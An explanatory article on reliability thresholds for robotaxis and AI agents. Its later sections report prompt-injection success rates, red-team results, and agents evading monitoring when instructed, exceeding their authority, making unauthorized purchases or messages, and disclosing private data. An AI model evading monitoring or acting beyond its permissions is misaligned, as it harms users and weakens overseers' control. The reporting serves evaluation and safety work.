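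In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a San Francisco freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in a traffic lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes this crash because it covers only surface streets and only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. Police data on human drivers also exclude vehicles that nothing touched, so the contact rule is fair, but it leaves out some of the harm a badly stopped car can cause.

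The problem is much worse when many cars stop together. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the junctions as four-way stops, as is standard, but clusters of them stalled at intersections. On July 4, 2026, crowds at a fireworks show gridlocked the north of the city, and several stranded Waymos ran out of battery and had to wait for tow trucks, according to Silicon Canals. In Wuhan, China, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis shut down across the city in early April 2026, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

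Failures like these affect many cars at once because cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions, and a power cut creates those conditions all over a city. Human drivers react to a dark traffic light in many different ways, so if one freezes, the next probably won't. Cars in a driverless fleet may also share maps, remote staff and a phone network, any of which can fail or become overloaded. The fireworks night was less clearly a software failure, since the crowds trapped human drivers too, but a fleet with low batteries can still turn a traffic jam into a lasting blockage.

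A reliability figure doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each works without stalling on 99.99% of days. If the cars fail independently, one stalls about every ten days, and a tow truck can deal with it. If they always fail together, all 1,000 block the streets on the same day about once every 27 years on average. The average number of failures per car is the same, but fire trucks may not be able to get through when every car stalls at once.

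### Tesla's driverless cars

Far less is known about Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, according to Understanding AI. Every car in the service still carried a human monitor in July, so those two don't count as driverless crashes. Tesla also blacks out its crash descriptions, so outsiders can't judge how serious a crash was or what the car did wrong.

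Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, and the only public figure for Tesla's driverless driving is a total of 380,000 miles by July 2026. Even if nobody was hurt in those miles, the true rate could be as high as about eight injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the human rate in the IIHS study. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have a 57% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash. Tesla has since registered many more robotaxis in Texas, but nobody outside the company can update the estimate without newer mileage figures.

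The cars also don't run late at night. In October 2026 Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said the main obstacle to later hours was avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a fair comparison with human drivers would have to exclude their driving at those hours.

Other companies' records have similar gaps. Apollo Go has driven more than 118 million miles without drivers, but China publishes no crash data. Zoox and May Mobility, which runs small services in several American cities, together reported seven injury crashes from August 2025 to mid-March 2026, some with a human supervisor on board. In one, May Mobility's safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel. The hand kept the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant.

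Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its mileage by month, location and type of operation, and that NHTSA stop companies from blacking out entire crash descriptions. Both changes would take little effort, since the companies already have the information.

### What a threshold would have caught

A limit on the average crash rate would not have revealed any of Waymo's main failures, because its cars would have easily met that limit even while passing school buses and driving into closed lanes.

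A separate limit for each type of situation would have worked better. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 50. It would have only a 0.2% chance of getting through a test of 300 varied bus encounters without an error. Developers can stage lane closures, flooded roads and fire scenes in the same way. These situations were easy to foresee, because school buses and traffic cones are part of ordinary driving, and Cruise's cars were already obstructing emergency crews in 2023.

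Waymo's release criteria include traffic law and stranded cars, so its unpublished targets may have been too loose, or its tests may have left out the relevant situations.

Such tests become much harder as the fleet grows. If Waymo's cars met 1,000 freeway closures a day, they could pass 300 tests without a failure and still wrongly enter about ten closures a day. At 99.99% reliability per closure, they would wrongly enter one every ten days, but demonstrating that reliability would take tests on about 30,000 varied closures, nearly all of them simulated. Testing to such a threshold can therefore catch a common flaw before release, but a rare one may appear only when thousands of cars are on the road.

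Because of the mass stoppages, a standard should include a limit for the whole fleet, such as the largest number of cars that may block a district at once. A car can pass every test at a dark traffic light and still be part of a citywide stoppage. To check that its fleet stays within the limit, a company would have to simulate a blackout with all its cars on the road, including the surge of requests to its remote staff, and repeat the simulation whenever the fleet grew substantially.

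Repairs also need to meet a reliability threshold. If Waymo had been required to pass new lane-closure tests, chosen by someone outside the company, before its cars returned to the freeway, it might have found the remaining flaw before three of them drove into a construction zone in November.

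## Do these thresholds fit general-purpose AI assistants and agents?

Engineers can test a repaired robotaxi on lane closures because people agree on what a lane closure is and what a car should do there. Tests of general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT are rarely this clear. People ask them about almost any subject, and the same models now also work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company database.

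A general-purpose assistant has no fixed operating domain, so its developer can't list the situations it will meet or test them in proportion to how often they occur. Failure is also harder to define than a collision. For example, two doctors may disagree about whether a reply to a frightened patient was good enough.

Some users also try to cause failures. If a model resists 99.99% of independent attempts to misuse it, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone who succeeds can then tell others how to do it.

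General-purpose assistants also have far more users than any robotaxi service. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week by February 2026, according to its maker's *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026). If each of them asked one question a week, 99.99% reliability would still allow 90,000 failures a week. Because so many people use the same few models, one bad update can affect a large share of users at once.

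### Four dimensions of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to measure these problems in agents. It uses twelve metrics to measure four dimensions of reliability drawn from safety-critical engineering.

| Dimension | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, actions and costs |
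| Robustness | Compared success rates with and without tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Compared each agent's stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | Had another AI model check the record of each run for broken rules and rate the harm |

For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because users can learn to avoid a task that always fails. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal rate, so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

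A predictable agent succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and it reports more confidence in its successes than in its failures. An agent that reported 70% confidence in every answer and was right 70% of the time would meet the first requirement, but its confidence reports wouldn't help users decide which answers to check.

To calculate the safety score, the researchers multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the harm, then subtract the result from 1. They left this score out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a small chance of catastrophic harm.

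The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that an earlier review had found free of errors. Success rates rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Most handled tool faults well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

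Newer models estimated their average success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. They also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These scores are not probabilities, so nobody can convert them into nines. Princeton's *Agent*, a results page for GPT-5.5, gives that model an overall reliability of 0.89 on the benchmark where it succeeded 79.5% of the time, and 0.79 on the one where it succeeded 62.8%. The benchmarks are also too small to test a strict threshold. An agent that completed all 26 airline tasks five times without an error would show, at best, that it fails less than once in about 43 runs. The study is better evidence of which weaknesses persist than of how close any agent is to 99.99%.

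Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy unless accuracy is nearly perfect. For example, two agents might each succeed on 90% of tasks. If one always fails the same tenth, a company can give those tasks to a person, but if the other fails at random, someone has to check all its work.

### Newer models

Tests of more recent models suggest that consistency is improving. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of about 500 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, succeeded in 58.3% of single runs, about the same as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 (59.2%). But Astra succeeded all 20 times on 46.9% of the tasks, compared with 25.4% for Sonnet.

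Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs. Over 20 runs of each task, it completed 241 tasks (47.5%) every time and never completed 106. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, it would have completed almost none of them all 20 times. Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, so a company could in principle learn which work to give it. But even 20 successes on one task are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

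Which agent is best also depends on whether someone can check several attempts. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, compared with 36 for Astra, but Astra solved more tasks in all five runs (15, compared with nine for Opus). *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents in a video-game engine, found that success rates were about 31 percentage points lower when all five runs had to succeed than when one success was enough.

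Repeated attempts are useful when engineers can test a program before they install it, but much less useful when an agent sends payments, because a correct second payment doesn't cancel a wrong first one. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) makes this point about agents whose actions have side effects. The models it tested had success rates of 85% to 92% when one success in five attempts was enough, but 42% to 86% when all five had to succeed.

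Agents' success rates drop more in difficult environments. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared tasks with versions that had hazards added to the environment. The success rate of the five strongest models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. Retrying helped little. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 93% of the time in a single attempt without hazards, but only 44% of the time with them, even with the best of four attempts counted. The high robustness scores in the Princeton study mostly reflect milder changes, such as reordered data, so they may be a poor guide to performance in messier workplaces.

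None of these results comes close to four nines. But researchers choose hard tasks to tell models apart, so an agent that fails half of these tasks may fail far fewer ordinary ones.

### Restricting agents instead of waiting

Companies have mostly dealt with unreliable agents by limiting what they can do. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

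Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't choose a different goal. Another agent investigates faults in a company's computer systems and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change the systems itself. Other agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where automatic checks run before any change reaches the real system.

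These limits give an agent something like an operating domain, and shorter tasks have fewer steps over which errors can accumulate. The limits also depend on people, whose attention may lapse as drivers' does.

The survey covered April to November 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks, so its percentages may not describe companies generally or agents today. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal benchmark and relied on user feedback and comparisons between versions. Many companies therefore probably could not tell whether their agents met a numerical threshold.

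### Agents that browse, buy and send messages

Agents for the general public have had fewer restrictions. In 2025, developers tended to release them to small groups first. That August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered a browser agent to 1,000 subscribers. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reported tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Rabanser and colleagues report that Operator, a browsing agent OpenAI released the same year, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

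By 2026 the published failure rates were lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The agents followed a policy on when to ask the user for approval.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the types tested | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of private data | 8.8% | 4.5% |
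| Unauthorized message | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary users should see fewer. But a company that required 99.99% reliability on these tests would not have released either model.

In late September OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers and use people's connected accounts. On a harder set of office tasks, 0.84% of runs ended in a severe unintended outcome. In another test, researchers gave a dot a series of related tasks with changing permissions. It moderately exceeded its authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of these violations was severe. A failure rate per run therefore means little for an always-on agent unless the developer also says how long a run is.

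Some scores for resisting attacks were much higher. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's prompt-injection attacks and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. These scores apply only to the attacks tested. Gray Swan, an outside security company, tried up to 15 attacks per scenario and estimated that at least one would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for the previous model.

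Here too, the result depends heavily on whether the unit is an email or a trial. OpenAI ran 100 trials in which a dot received 500 emails, 166 of them malicious, and none of the 16,600 attacks worked. If each malicious email is an independent test, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in about 5,500 would succeed. If attacks within a trial tend to succeed or fail together, we can conclude only that an attack would succeed in fewer than about one trial in 33.

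OpenAI launched dots while it was still fixing known weaknesses. It judged that "deployment is appropriate given the conditions required to exploit them", because successful attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. That argument is reasonable for casual attackers but weaker for criminals, who can prepare one attack and use it on thousands of victims.

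### Conversations with people in distress

An assistant can also do serious harm without using any tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is 1.35 million people a week.

OpenAI's models have become better at responding to conversations about suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behavior in 91% of difficult test conversations on these subjects, up from 77%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe replies in 93.4% of difficult self-harm cases taken from real use. In longer conversations with simulated users, 90.1% of its replies were safe.

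The table applies these rates to the 1.35 million people. The number of critical replies each person gets is an assumption.

| Share of acceptable replies | Poor replies a week, one critical reply each | Poor replies a week, ten critical replies each |
|---|---|---|
| 90.1% | 134,000 | 1.34 million |
| 93.4% | 89,000 | 891,000 |
| 99.99% | 135 | 1,350 |

The true number is probably much lower than the first two rows suggest, because OpenAI selected test cases that earlier models had handled badly and tested the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For real conversations, it published only a relative improvement, an estimated 65% fewer noncompliant replies after the October update. It did not publish the rate that remained, so outsiders can't tell how many noncompliant replies people receive.

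The scores also depend on who judges the replies. OpenAI uses language models to check whether a reply breaks its policies. When clinicians judged replies for the October update, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

That disagreement makes a 99.99% standard for "good" replies almost meaningless. Even a grader with a 1% error rate would be too inaccurate to check it. If 99.99% of a million replies were acceptable, the grader would find nearly all of the 100 poor ones but also reject about 10,000 good ones.

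A very strict threshold makes more sense for a narrow failure that nearly every clinician would recognize, such as giving a suicidal person instructions for self-harm. A looser one could cover tone and completeness, so that the worst failures have the strictest limit, as in aviation. A developer would also have to measure false alarms, since a model that treated every sad message as an emergency might discourage people from talking.

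### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has long argued that it needs public use to find such problems. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it wrote that "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of making AI safer, because laboratory research can't predict every way people will use or abuse a system. It calls this approach iterative deployment.

For example, tests and real use gave different results for the August update. In simulated self-harm conversations, the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9%, but OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the new model with real users. It released the update and planned to keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

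Evidence from real use should count because it includes behavior that test writers didn't imagine. For an earlier model, OpenAI explained that its pre-release tests are closer to a worst case, while live measurements show how often problems occur and how users' behavior changes.

But a trial with real users can easily miss a rare problem. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose 1% of replies to these messages are poor, and a new model doubles that rate. In a trial with a million messages, the number of poor replies would rise from about five to ten, which could be chance. In a trial with 20 million, it would rise from about 100 to 200, and the increase would be obvious if the graders recognized the poor replies.

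There are also ethical objections. A person in crisis has not volunteered for an experiment, and the company may never learn what happened after the conversation ended, so it can miss the most serious failures. By February 2026 a California court had combined several mental health lawsuits about ChatGPT into one proceeding, and OpenAI expected more.

Defenders can point to a later update that, according to OpenAI, raised safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company had acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and said it was strengthening them. Withholding the assistant would also have drawbacks, since some people may find it easier to confide in than a person.

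These are good reasons to keep learning after release, but they don't show that every weakness could only have been found through public use. Developers can simulate long conversations and ask clinicians to review them before release. Iterative deployment is most defensible for mistakes that a company can detect and reverse, such as a wrong refund, and least defensible when a single failure could kill someone.

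### Forecasting rare outputs

Developers could rely less on the public if small tests predicted rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make such predictions. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so even a prompt that got a safe reply has some chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers estimate that chance for every prompt in a test, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful text. They then use extreme value theory, which engineers also apply to near misses on the road, to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

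Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-10¹² chance of a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10⁹ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 12 to 9. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 3.8 for a million prompts, so the worst of them will produce a harmful reply about once in 6,300 attempts. A developer could estimate this without seeing any harmful replies in the original test.

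The forecasts worked for several kinds of behavior, including help with dangerous chemistry, in sets of prompts up to 1,000 times as large as the test. But ChatGPT gets at least 900 million messages a week, so forecasting even one week of its use while staying within that 1,000-fold range would require a test of roughly a million prompts.

The method also assumes that the public will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Attackers will search for different ones, and ordinary users may find new uses. Small errors in the trend also matter. If the exponent in the example shrank by 35% instead of 25% after the first 1,000 prompts, the worst of a million prompts would cause a failure about once in 300 attempts.

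These forecasts are therefore better for finding problems to fix and deciding how far to expand a release than for certifying a failure rate. They still provide far more information from a test than simply counting failures does.

### Release conditions for catastrophic risks

For the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, developers usually set conditions based on what a model can do rather than a reliability figure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's published frameworks also link safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

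GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it anyway, but trained it to refuse harmful requests and added software that detects misuse. The company also monitors the model whenever it uses tools. OpenAI reports that in tests designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

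That refusal rate covers only one layer, so it does not measure the chance that an attack succeeds. The layers can also share weaknesses. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. For the launch of dots, an internal advisory group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public account does not include a probability of catastrophe.

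A probability would be hard to defend because few comparable disasters have happened. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack, 1% get past the safeguards, and 1% of those succeed. That gives an expected 0.1 successful attacks a year. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.004 to 2.7. A company that published 0.1 would be claiming precision it did not have, and would have to explain why the public should accept that risk.

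*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests using such numbers indirectly. A company would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep the risk below that level. It would base most release decisions on capabilities, because they are easier to measure than risk. In the example, if the tolerable level were 0.01 attacks a year, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of attempts instead of 99%. The paper argues that risk estimates should have a more direct role if they become more reliable, and that regulators should ultimately set the tolerable level.

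This seems better than leaving the number unstated. Even if the estimate is poor, outsiders could see which assumption the decision depends on and challenge it.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should define measurable levels of risk, allow a safety margin, and release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words or scores rather than numbers. As with driverless cars, the developer sets the criterion and officials examine it.

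In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It was one of three major proposals before Congress in early December, none of which had become law. The company that profits from the release would no longer make the final decision, but the regulator would still have to decide what evidence is good enough.
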